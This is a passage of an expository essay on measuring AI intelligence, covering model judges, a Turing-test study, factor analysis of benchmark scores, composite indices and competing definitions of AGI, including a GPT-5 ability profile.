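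Better instructions can help. Soumik asked the judges to score each answer on accuracy, completeness and other criteria, explain their reasoning, and then repeat the comparison with the answers in reverse order. Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human votes rose by 11.5 percentage points. But human votes are also sensitive to style, so a model judge could agree with them perfectly and still overrate a fluent answer.

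### The Turing test

Turing's test of 1950 also relies on human judges, but their task is to tell a person from a machine. Each judge exchanges written messages with both, and both try to convince the judge that they are the human. The machine passes if judges cannot reliably tell which is which. Turing thought people would then have no grounds for calling the person intelligent but not the machine.

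Joseph Weizenbaum's program Eliza was an early sign that human judges might be too easily convinced. It only followed fixed rules, and researchers now call the tendency to see human qualities in such simple systems the Eliza effect.

For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the three-party version of the test with 126 psychology students and 158 people recruited online. In each game, an interrogator chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was human. They analysed 1,023 games. In some, GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 received a persona prompt, an instruction to act as a shy 19-year-old who likes internet culture, uses some slang and usually writes fewer than five words. The table shows how often interrogators took each machine for the human.

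| Machine | With the persona prompt | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56% | 38% |
| Eliza | not applicable | 23% |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 21% |

Interrogators guessing at random would pick the machine as the human 50% of the time. With the persona prompt, interrogators in both groups chose GPT-4.5 significantly more often than the real person. Their low rate of choosing Eliza shows that they weren't just guessing, although they still chose it over a person in nearly a quarter of its games. Some did so because they thought an AI would not be so rude or sarcastic.

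There is a reasonable case for treating a pass in the Turing test as evidence of intelligence. An interrogator can ask about anything and follow up on a weak answer, which is impossible with a fixed list of questions. The machine also has to seem more human than a real person in the same test. Jones and Bergen argue that superficial tricks might cause a machine to fail but could not be enough to make it win.

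The persona prompt is the best evidence on the other side. It doubled GPT-4.5's success rate, but it gave the model a character and a way of writing and presumably didn't improve its reasoning. It also told the model not to show much knowledge of the world, and not knowing something was one of the most reliable signs of a human. Only 12% of interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning, while 61% of games included small talk. Interrogators most often cited the style of the language when they explained their choices.

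Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test fundamentally measures resemblance to a person and should count as one piece of evidence about intelligence among others. That seems right, because staying in character through an unpredictable conversation takes skill with language, but an observer learns little from five minutes of small talk about whether the model could plan a journey or find an error in a contract.

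The persona prompt also shows that no one style always helps. Long, neatly formatted answers win votes on a leaderboard, but they would quickly reveal a machine in a Turing test, where short messages without full stops did better. In both cases, wording changed the judges' verdict without changing the model's ability.

### How people extrapolate from answers they have seen

A user who judges one answer accurately must still guess what else the model can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the way people make this guess the "human generalization function". They asked survey participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how it had answered another question and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including law,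 mathematics and logic puzzles.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. For instance, they inferred nothing about arithmetic from a correct answer about a television comedy. When they did generalise, they did so fairly predictably, much as they would with a person. Somebody who can solve a college physics problem can almost certainly do elementary mathematics, so people expected the same of a model.

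Models often broke these expectations. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, correctly worked out how much extra income people would spend, but got a simple sum wrong. It kept track of three football players who swapped positions, but failed at an almost identical problem.

A better model can therefore produce worse results in use. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus. A user who sees the second model solve an advanced problem may trust it with basic calculus too and get wrong answers, while a user of the first model soon learns to ask it only for arithmetic.

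Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight models by comparing people's predicted confidence in the models with the models' actual answers. For a user willing to rely on a model that seemed more than 50% likely to be right, GPT-4 matched expectations best, scoring 0.569 out of 1. For a cautious user who required 99% confidence, it came last with 0.379, but the best model scored only 0.392. The comparison also used a program's predictions of human beliefs, not new judgements by people. The result suggests that a more capable model can invite misplaced trust, but it is weaker evidence that it usually does. GPT-4 and Llama 2 are also old now, and people's expectations may have changed with experience.

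The survey shows that people can extrapolate wrongly even from a correct answer. It did not vary how well the answers were written, so it cannot show whether fluent wording makes people extrapolate further.

### Grading against known answers

Judges should not know which model wrote an answer, because a well-known model's name can change the rating of the same text. *BiasScope* (2026) lists this among the biases of model judges. But hiding the name does not remove the effect of style. The crowd workers who rated the imitation models did not know which answers came from ChatGPT, and they still missed the difference in knowledge.

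An answer key solves part of this problem, but many useful tasks, such as writing a letter of complaint or summarising a meeting, have no single correct answer. Evaluators can instead pay experts to read the responses closely, or check the facts separately from the overall impression. Arena now offers a version of its text and search ratings adjusted for factuality.

Even when a test has an answer key, a model may have memorised the answers, and graders can't tell from one result how it will do on the next question. Graders using a key would have marked both of Llama 2's football problems accurately, but anyone who saw only the first result would still have expected the model to solve the second. Researchers have to compare the results of many models on many tests to find out whether success on one kind of question goes with success on others.

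## What the common factor in benchmark scores shows

Several researchers have found that models that score well on one text benchmark usually score well on others, as Spearman found with schoolchildren. Factor analysis of model scores also produces a large general factor, but this does not establish that the models have general intelligence. In models, as in people, a large factor can arise without any general ability, and it can reflect only the kinds of task that the tests contain.

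### From a table of scores to a first component

The analysis starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The researcher rescales every column to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that benchmarks with widely spread scores don't count for more than the others, and then calculates the correlation between every pair of columns. The results form a square table, the correlation matrix, with 1s along the diagonal because every benchmark correlates perfectly with itself.

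The researcher then looks for one number per model that best summarises its whole row. This number, the first principal component, is a weighted sum of the model's scores. Its weights are the ones that make the sum vary as much as possible from model to model, on the condition that their squares add up to 1. The variance of the sum is the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix. Each of the K rescaled benchmarks has a variance of 1, so the component explains a share equal to this eigenvalue divided by K. If every pair of benchmarks has the same positive correlation r, the share is:

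(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

If five benchmarks all correlate with each other at 0.8, the share is 84%. With no correlation, it is still 20%, so the baseline for comparison is 20%, not zero.

Factor analysis in the strict sense analyses only the variation that benchmarks share, leaving out variation specific to each benchmark, including random error. Some studies report the common factor's share of all variation and others its share of the common variation, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

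### The size of the factor

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 text tests. The 2024 journal version uses March 2024 scores from Hugging Face, a website where developers share open models. Ilić and Gignac removed 85% of the 3,862 models listed there because many were near copies of one another.

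All the tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for mental tests in people. The general factor explained 66% of the variation in scores, while in people it explains 40% to 50%. Part of the difference arises because a model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, so its scores contain less random error. Among the tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation was 0.63.

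Ilić and Gignac called the factor "artificial general ability" rather than general intelligence, partly because none of the tests measured spatial ability, and they expect general intelligence to show in both verbal and spatial tasks. A narrow set of tests can also make a factor look stronger than it is, and nine of the twelve tests came from one benchmark, MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects. But even the verbal subtests of the Wechsler scales correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60 in people, so similarity between the tests may not fully explain the factor's strength.

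Their other reason was that intelligence tests are supposed to contain unfamiliar problems. A model trained on a lot of text about medicine and law can answer questions on both without being good at solving new kinds of problems. The factor might therefore measure achievement, or how much a model has learned.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) tracks the factor over time. The data cover 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, but more than half of the scores are missing. Only 19 models had scores on all five main benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. For these models, the first component explained 90% of the variation in their scores.

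Krakauer then left out the science benchmark, for which fewer models had scores, and analysed each period separately:

| Release period | Models | Share explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer attributes the fall to specialisation. In 2023 most developers were building larger versions of similar models, but later some concentrated on programming or on models that reason at length before answering.

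The 64% figure is very weak evidence for this because it rests on only four models. Krakauer shuffled the scores in each column to see what share unrelated benchmarks would produce by chance. With seven models and four benchmarks, the share reached about 64% in one shuffle out of twenty, and high shares are even more likely with only four models. Four models are too few to tell whether the common factor had weakened or whether there was one at all.

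The earlier fall, from 92% to 80%, has somewhat better support. Krakauer found a similar fall, from 92% to 77%, on the five benchmarks, and argues that the passage of time cannot explain it because models within a period came out only months apart. But the period with the higher share lasted thirteen months and the other six, so general improvement had more time to raise all the scores together in the first period. The benchmarks were also getting too easy. When most models score close to the maximum, the remaining differences are largely noise, and correlations between scores fall even if the underlying abilities are still correlated.

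### A fourth test

The result depends on the choice of tests. Suppose an evaluator gives many models written tests in history, law and biology, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.8. The first component then explains (1 + 2 × 0.8) / 3, or 87%, of the variation, and each test has a loading of 0.93 on it.

The evaluator now adds a fourth test, in which the models steer a simulated boat. Its scores correlate at only 0.1 with each of the others:

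| | History | Law | Biology | Boat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Law | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Biology | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Boat | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |

The largest eigenvalue of this matrix is 2.62, so the first component explains 2.62 / 4, or about 65%, of the total variance. The three written tests still have loadings of 0.93, but the boat test's loading is only about 0.17. Squaring that gives 0.03, so the component accounts for 3% of the variance in steering scores.

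The evaluator could easily miss this, because all the correlations are positive and 65% is more than the general factor usually explains in people. A common rule is to keep only components with an eigenvalue above 1. The second component, which consists almost entirely of steering, has an eigenvalue of 0.98, so someone following the rule would discard it and report a single general factor.

Before the boat test, the evaluator had only the history, law and biology scores. The 87% figure was correct for those three subjects, but no calculation on their scores could have shown how the models would steer. Similarly, Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests can't show how models would do on spatial ability, short-term memory or speed, because none of the tests covers those abilities.

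Krakauer's data contain a milder case. A sixth benchmark, MMLU-Pro, is a harder test of general knowledge, and its correlation with the programming benchmark was only 0.04. With all six benchmarks included, the first component explained about 62% of the variance. Programming had a weight of 0.20 in that component, while both general-knowledge tests, the graduate science test and competition mathematics had weights of 0.44 to 0.47. Only nine models had all six scores, so some of the difference from 90% may come from the change of models.

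### Why scores rise together

A shared ability is one possible cause of the correlations. A model that has learned to follow a long argument could use that skill in law, biology and mathematics. This explanation resembles Spearman's explanation of g.

Model size is another possible explanation for the common factor. Larger models have more parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and they tend to do better at almost everything. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the number of parameters and the general factor. The gains were steepest up to about 10 billion parameters and more gradual after that. Greater size could improve a real general ability or many separate abilities at once.

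Overlapping training data could also make benchmark scores correlate. Most developers train on large parts of the web, which contains history, medicine and code. A developer that collects more web data, or filters it better, will probably see several scores rise, even if the model learns each subject separately. This resembles Thomson's account of human intelligence.

Developers also know which benchmarks their customers and competitors look at. A company with enough money to prepare its model for a mathematics benchmark can usually prepare it for the popular programming and science benchmarks too. Scores on these benchmarks will then correlate partly because some companies put more effort into preparing for all of them. Krakauer names both shared data and this kind of preparation as differences from human testing but does not measure the effect of either.

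Release date creates a correlation most easily of all. Suppose that old models average 30 points on each of three tests and new models average 70. Within each generation the standard deviation is 10 and the tests are completely uncorrelated, so an old model that is good at history is no more likely than any other old model to be good at law. If a researcher combines equal numbers of old and new models, the gap between the generations adds a variance of 20² = 400 to every test. The variation within each generation adds 10² = 100. Only the first part is common to the tests, so the correlation between any two of them is:

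400 / (400 + 100) = 0.8

The correlation is the same as in the history, law and biology example, and the first component again explains 87% of the variation. That component would correctly identify the newer models, but it would not help a buyer choose between two of them.

Researchers can test for such effects by predicting each score from a model's release date or size and then analysing only the difference between the actual and predicted scores. Krakauer used release date, as did Zhu (2026) in *One Capability or Many?*, with a much newer set of models from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard of July 2026. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis from the University of Oxford, used the parameter counts of 4,395 open models.

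| Study | What the researcher removed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | Release date | First component's share of all variation | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | Release date | First factor's share of common variation | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* | Model size | Average correlation between tests | 0.64 | 0.48 |

In all three studies, a considerable part of the common factor remains after accounting for release date or model size, so date or size alone does not explain it. How much the factor shrinks is less certain. In Zhu's study, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from −5.3 to 32.7 percentage points, which includes zero. Zhu also warns against treating everything associated with release date as an illusion, because newer models really are better.

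These adjustments do not separate a shared ability from shared data or preparation for benchmarks, because two companies can release models of the same size in the same week after very different preparation. To separate them, researchers would need to know what each model was trained on, and Ilić and Gignac could not get this information for enough models.

### Narrower abilities under the general factor

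Even if a general factor is real, it may hide narrower abilities in models. Researchers disagree about how many there are. Zhu describes an earlier study that found three factors in 29 models and 27 tasks, and another that found eight in 60 models and 44 benchmarks. The number of factors found depends on both the data and the rule for deciding which factors to keep.

The Oxford thesis compared several ways of finding the abilities behind benchmark scores, using 19 tasks such as detecting sarcasm and keeping track of objects as people swap them. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the common variation. The thesis argues that this factor mostly reflects model size. It proposes a hybrid method that assumes size influences a model's abilities, which then influence its scores, with some random error. The hybrid produced no dominant factor, and its three largest factors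 accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variation.

The thesis's own results cast doubt on size as the explanation for this change. The hybrid also used a different scale for the scores, which accounts for guessing and for slower progress near the maximum. A version with the new scale but no size information gave almost the same split of 41%, 37% and 14%, so the change of scale was enough to break up the dominant factor. In Zhu's data, a similar change of scale did the opposite, raising the first factor's share to 91.8%. The dominance of a general factor can thus depend heavily on technical choices that most leaderboard readers never see.

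Krakauer looked for narrower abilities by subtracting the first component and correlating what was left. Competition mathematics and graduate science then correlated at 0.59, and school mathematics and programming at 0.53. School mathematics and graduate science correlated at −0.80. Krakauer concludes that some abilities improve at the expense of others.

The groupings are plausible, but the negative correlations are weaker evidence of a trade-off than they seem. The five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in the first component, so subtracting it leaves each model with five numbers that add up to almost zero, and if some are positive, others have to be negative. For five tests with similar leftover variation, this alone produces an average correlation of −0.25, and Krakauer's average was −0.24. A model could improve at both kinds of task and still show this pattern if it improved more at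 one than at the other.

### Stated links between abilities

Factor analysis groups tests by their correlations, but researchers have to interpret what each group means. A factor that includes two mathematics tests might reflect mathematical reasoning or familiarity with exam questions. Psychologists check such interpretations by looking at whether tests of the same ability correlate strongly with each other (convergent validity) and less strongly with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity).

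Ilić and Gignac's results do badly on the second check. A test of algebra, statistics and econometrics correlated 0.86 with a test of health knowledge, but only 0.63 and 0.73 with two other mathematics tests. Those two tests were short, which lowers their correlations. A standard correction for random error raises the three figures to about 0.91, 0.70 and 0.89. The algebra test still correlates most strongly with the health test, so the scores give little support for a separate mathematical ability.

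Freiesleben (2026) argues in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that before researchers build a test, they should state how they expect the ability to relate to other abilities and to particular measurements. This set of expected links is called a nomological network, an idea from a 1955 article by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. For reasoning, the network might include tasks such as continuing a number sequence or judging a logical argument, and researchers would also state how closely they expect reasoning to correlate with memory or general knowledge.

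Freiesleben prefers this approach to two others. On the causal view, a test of reasoning is valid only if reasoning exists inside the model and causes the scores. This is hard to establish because researchers studying models' internals have mostly found mechanisms for narrow operations, such as addition. On the inferential view, researchers ask whether the evidence supports a particular use of a score. This avoids the question of what exists inside the model but gives them little help in defining reasoning.

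Freiesleben suggests starting from a well-tested theory of human abilities, partly because people who read that a model can "reason" will understand the word as they would for a person. Freiesleben accepts the risk that abilities may correlate differently in models. The approach is easier to apply to models than to people, because it is difficult to give the same people dozens of tests. Researchers who write down their expected correlations before testing can also find out that they were wrong, which is unlikely if they name a factor only after seeing it.

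### Economic benchmarks

Zhu used a related approach to ask whether benchmarks of paid work measure anything that other benchmarks do not. Some of these "economic" benchmarks consist of professional tasks, and others require a model to use software tools over several steps. Artificial Analysis lists them beside its tests of knowledge, science and instruction following. Reporting their scores separately helps a buyer only if they add information to the overall score.

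The study included 96 model configurations with scores on 12 benchmarks, four of them economic. A configuration is a model with a particular setting, such as a high or low amount of reasoning. Zhu fixed the hypotheses and thresholds before the analysis and then ran two tests.

In the structural test, Zhu checked whether the economic benchmarks formed their own factor after adjusting for release date. They did not, because only one factor passed the threshold and it covered all the benchmarks. The four economic benchmarks separated from the rest only when Zhu extracted three factors, more than the threshold allowed.

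For the predictive test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A plain average of the eleven scores explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement was small but statistically clear, which suggests that the benchmarks contain more than one kind of information.

Both results can be right. The leftover pattern needed an eigenvalue above 1.57 to count as a second factor, and it reached only 0.91. A pattern below that threshold can still improve predictions a little, much as steering was a separate skill in the invented example even though its eigenvalue was just below 1.

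The predictive result has limits too. The advantage of three factors appeared with simple linear methods, which predicted best overall, but reversed with methods based on decision trees. Three factors also improved predictions for most of the eight other benchmarks, so the extra information was not specific to paid work. Zhu always kept the other three economic benchmarks among the predictors, but finding out whether economic benchmarks add something that academic ones lack would require hiding all four at once.

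### The case for a single score

Zhu also found good evidence for a single score. A plain average predicted most of the variation in benchmarks it did not include, even some that involve long sequences of actions on a computer. Anyone who has to choose among dozens of models and cannot test them all would learn a lot from that average.

According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a 2024 study by Ruan and colleagues of 77 models' scores on seven benchmarks found that the first component explained about 80% of the variation. With three components, they used the results of weaker models alone to predict how stronger models would do on more complex tasks. These predictions were more accurate than ones based on model size or training compute.

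The thesis repeated this kind of comparison on its own data. It held out one of the 19 tasks, fitted predictors to the lowest 80% of the scores on that task, and used them to predict the highest 20%. The average squared error was 3.56 with model size alone, 1.47 with principal components and 1.16 with the hybrid. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant, but both did much better than size alone, so benchmark scores evidently contain useful information about a model beyond its size.

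A composite index puts such a summary into a single published number. The simplest kind is an average of several benchmark scores, but an average is misleading when models have taken different tests. Zhu describes a 2025 project by Ho and colleagues that placed 179 models on one scale using 38 benchmarks. One way to build such a scale comes from educational testing and works much like the formula for votes on Arena, with the benchmark as the opponent. Each model has an ability θ, and each benchmark has a difficulty β and a steepness α:

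expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(θ − β))

With a steepness of 1, a model with an ability of 2 should score 88% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 0, and 50% on one with a difficulty of 2. Two models' ratings can therefore be compared even if the models were tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models' results link those benchmarks. The index also reduces the effect of any one faulty benchmark.

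The formula represents each model's ability as a single number, θ, so two models with the same θ have the same predicted score on any given benchmark. It therefore cannot represent one model being better at law and the other at programming. This simplification is reasonable where scores rise together closely. The index can be useful even if the scores have no single cause, just as a price index summarises what households pay even though bread and train tickets become more expensive for different reasons.

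Zhu left the only benchmark with images out of the main analysis because too few models had scores on it. The 77% therefore describes how well results on text and computer tasks predict other results of the same kind. A buyer who needs a model for a warehouse robot cannot assume that the index will predict the model's performance in that job equally well.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, object to calling any such score a measure of intelligence. They point out that researchers have no agreed definition of intelligence and that so-called intelligence benchmarks do not reliably predict other results. For example, models that do better on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, do not always do better on LMArena (now Arena). This comparison alone is not strong evidence against ARC-AGI, because Arena votes partly reflect style.

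Dhar and colleagues propose measuring "generality" instead, which they define as a model's expected performance over a range of tasks, weighted by how often each task occurs. Researchers can calculate this without assuming that a hidden quality in the model produces the results. Dhar and colleagues also argue that the average is not enough, because one model may fail only at the hardest tasks while another with the same average fails at easy ones. They therefore add a measure that is higher when a model's successes cluster more tightly by difficulty. A weak model that solves only the easiest tasks could also get a high value, so the measure makes sense only alongside the average.

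Changing the name removes a claim that the scores cannot support, but the ranking still depends on the choice of tasks. Suppose one model scores 90% on written tasks and 10% on steering a boat, while another scores 60% on both. The first model's generality is 82% if nine tasks in ten are written, so it ranks higher, but if half the tasks involve steering, its generality falls to 50% and it ranks lower.

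## Definitions of general intelligence and scores on non-verbal tests

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of intelligence, as Dhar and colleagues point out, but some have proposed fairly exact ones. A model can do well by one of these definitions and badly by another, and some definitions require things that a written test does not measure.

### Three definitions

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range and level of its cognitive abilities. The paper bases its test on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities, which psychologists built from a century of factor analysis. The theory groups narrow abilities, such as arithmetic or spotting a target in a crowded picture, under broader ones. The test covers ten broad abilities worth 10 points each,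 and a system that scores 100 counts as AGI. Verbal fluency, which psychologists test by having people list words quickly, is a small part of one of the ten.

The AI researcher François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. He argues that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can buy it with more training data or built-in rules. Suppose that two programs play chess equally well, but one learned from a thousand games and the other from ten million. On Chollet's definition, the program that needed only a thousand games is more intelligent. In simplified form, his measure for a single task is:

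skill reached × difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

The difficulty of generalising depends on how far the task differs from what the system has already seen. Suppose two systems reach the same skill at the same difficulty. If one has a total of 2 units of knowledge and experience and the other has 1,000, the first gets a value 500 times as high. The full measure averages these values over many tasks.

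Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a language model, so Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles, which give the solver only a few examples and require only basic knowledge, such as what an object is and how to count. A later version, ARC-AGI-3, uses interactive games.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. After each action, the environment returns a new observation and a reward, a number that indicates how well the agent is doing. Their formula is:

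Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that can produce the environment. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards fit the scale.

The term 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, while one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about 1/1,000,000. A program that only plays chess gets a low total however well it plays, because it earns little reward in environments without chess.

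Nobody can calculate the exact total, because no method finds the shortest program for every environment. The lengths also depend on the programming language. The formula is therefore more useful as a definition of "general" than as a test.

The definitions give different roles to goals, sensing and action:

| Definition | Goals | Sensing | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Planning for a goal that someone else sets | Sight and hearing, but not touch | Speech, drawing and moving a pointer, but no other motor skills |
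| Chollet | Each task sets its own | Only what the task requires | Only what the task requires |
| Legg and Hutter | Every environment rewards some goal | An observation at every step | An action at every step |

Only Legg and Hutter make all three part of intelligence itself. Even their definition does not require a body, because the observations could be written messages and the actions typed replies. The agent also does not need to set its own goals, since the rewards come from the environment. But it must find out what earns a reward and adjust its behaviour over many steps, and a single exam answer shows little of that.

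Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors or limbs. Their definition includes planning, which they describe as devising a sequence of actions, but devising a plan is different from carrying it out.

### The case that text is enough

In a 2026 comment article in *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that current language models have general intelligence. The four authors come from philosophy, linguistics, data science and computer science. One of them, Leon Bergen, is not the Bergen of the Turing test study.

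They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Johnson explains in the University of California's account of the article that they look for breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and for depth within each. They compare models with individual people, so they do not require a model to know everything or avoid all mistakes, since no person does.

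They then consider evidence at three levels. A system at the Turing-test level can hold an adequate conversation. A system at the expert level can win olympiad gold medals and solve doctoral-level problems in several fields. A system at the superhuman level makes revolutionary discoveries. They claim the leading models have reached the expert level. They do not think general intelligence can require the superhuman level, because few people ever reach it.

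Chen and colleagues' best argument is that fairness requires judging models by the same standard as people. People judge one another's intelligence from conversation and problem-solving, without examining anyone's brain. If a stranger's letters showed an expert command of physics, law and poetry, hardly anyone would doubt the writer's intelligence just because they had never seen the writer move.

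Chen and colleagues use a similar comparison to answer critics who object that models have no body, and conclude that motor abilities are separable from general intelligence. People would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio. The physicist Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and this did not make him less intelligent.

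They accept that models do not form independent goals or act unprompted. But they compare a model to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that gives accurate answers only when asked, and argue that such a system would still be intelligent.

They also accept that models need far more examples than children do, but reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level is as good as one who took a single year. The two are equally good at chess, but this answers the objection only if intelligence is a matter of skill. Chollet denies that it is, and on his definition the player who needed one year showed more intelligence.

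### Replies to the case

In a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post about the article on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, Daniel Story objects that the article shifts its standard. The article defines general intelligence by the cognitive tasks that humans can do, some of which involve moving or handling things. But when critics raise such tasks, it dismisses them as a human-centred bias, although its own definition is centred on humans.

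Will Conner thinks the replies about aliens and Hawking miss the point. As he understands it, people who believe that intelligence needs a body think a generally intelligent system has to receive feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it, not that bodies are special in themselves. Hawking received such feedback and adapted to it all his life. Conner's objection is a better argument for interaction than for a body, because a model that runs a program, reads the error message and corrects the program also responds to feedback.

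The philosopher Tim Maudlin rejects the comparison with how people judge each other. He imagines a table that lists a good reply to every possible typed message. The table would pass any written test, but nobody would call it intelligent. When a person writes a good answer unaided, readers also know that a human brain produced it, and Maudlin considers this evidence of intelligence, not prejudice. The research on vocabulary supports him to some extent, since a large vocabulary predicts reasoning in people partly because of how they learn words.

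Maudlin grants that such a table might have to be larger than the visible universe. His example shows that an unintelligent system could produce good text. Whether an actual model is such a system is a separate question, and results on new problems are relevant to it.

In *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) also argues that people and models are not comparable. Nobody fully understands how the human mind produces behaviour, but engineers know the principle behind language models, which is the statistical prediction of text. Vannacci thinks this principle is enough to explain what models do, without supposing that they understand anything. To establish that a model has general intelligence, researchers would need to find behaviour that this principle cannot fully explain.

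No machine could meet this standard, because a machine's behaviour always comes from its mechanism. By the same standard, a person would have no intelligence if neuroscientists could explain every step they take to solve an equation, and few would accept that conclusion.

*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, is the longer version of another reply in *Nature*. They say that AGI originally meant flexible competence across many environments, as in Legg and Hutter's definition, and that Chen and colleagues have weakened it. Marcus is also one of the many co-authors of *A Definition of AGI*.

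They argue that the same output can come from different processes. In one study they cite, language models and people often gave news sources the same reliability ratings. But where the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models usually gave a confident rating. An evaluator who looked only at the cases where the models and people agreed would have expected the models to be cautious too.

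Quattrociocchi and colleagues also say that current models lack persistent goals, struggle with long chains of reasoning and rely on people to set up and correct their work. These claims would matter a lot under Legg and Hutter's definition. But they are about particular systems in early 2026, and tests of newer models could overturn them.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, argued in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) that making language models larger would not be enough, because they have no direct experience of the reality that text describes. He proposed a system that learns how the world works largely by observing it, and chooses actions by predicting their results.

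Chen and colleagues use a less demanding definition of such a "world model", in which a system has one if it can predict what would happen if circumstances were different. A model might correctly write that a glass will fall if someone pushes it off a table, but a robot that has to catch the glass needs to know where it will be a fifth of a second from now.

Even if Chen and colleagues are right about what "intelligence" means, their conclusion doesn't help a buyer who needs a robot. If motor abilities are separable from general intelligence, a system can have general intelligence and be unable to carry a box. It can also lack independent goals, if those are separable too. A definition that leaves out more abilities is easier to satisfy with a text score, but the buyer can then infer less about what the system can do.

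### The ability profile of GPT-5

Hendrycks and colleagues publish a separate score for each of their ten abilities:

| Ability (maximum 10 points) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
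| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Written questions can test most of what the first four abilities cover. GPT-5 scored 36 of the 40 points for these (90%), but only 21 of the 60 points for the other six (35%). Assuming that it would also score 90% on the other six would overestimate its total of 57 by 33 points.

The table also contains evidence that abilities improve together. Seven of the ten scores rose in two years, including those for vision and hearing, but the gains were uneven. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but still had no points for storing long-term memories, which includes remembering a user's correction and applying it in later conversations.

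Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, so a model may lose as many points for failing to remember an hour-long film as for not knowing several branches of science.

These scores are also old. The project website where Hendrycks and colleagues present the definition gives results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the profile cannot show which gaps remain in late-2026 models.

### What an average hides

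Averaging lets high scores on some abilities make up for a complete lack of another. A model that scores 90% on all ten abilities has the same average as one that scores 100% on nine of them and 0% on long-term memory.

Suppose models A and B are given a job with ten steps, each of which depends on a different ability. If the score is the chance of completing a step and the steps are independent, model A finishes the job 0.9^10, or about 35%, of the time. Model B never finishes it, because it always fails at the step that requires memory. On a job without that step, B always succeeds and A succeeds 0.9^9, or about 39%, of the time. The better model therefore depends on the job, and a buyer cannot tell which to choose from their averages, which are both 90%.

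One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. Model A still gets 90%, but B and GPT-5 both get 0. This is too severe for GPT-5, since a system with no abilities would also get 0.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes combining lenient and strict kinds of average. By this measure, GPT-5 scores about 24% instead of 57%. The drop shows how much the total depends on assuming that strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another.

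A buyer could also choose a system without an overall score. According to CHIA, an AI research centre at the University of Cambridge, an article in *Science* argues against treating progress as a single ladder towards human-level intelligence. The article instead proposes asking whether a system has the right strengths and weaknesses for a particular role.

### IQ questions in words and pictures

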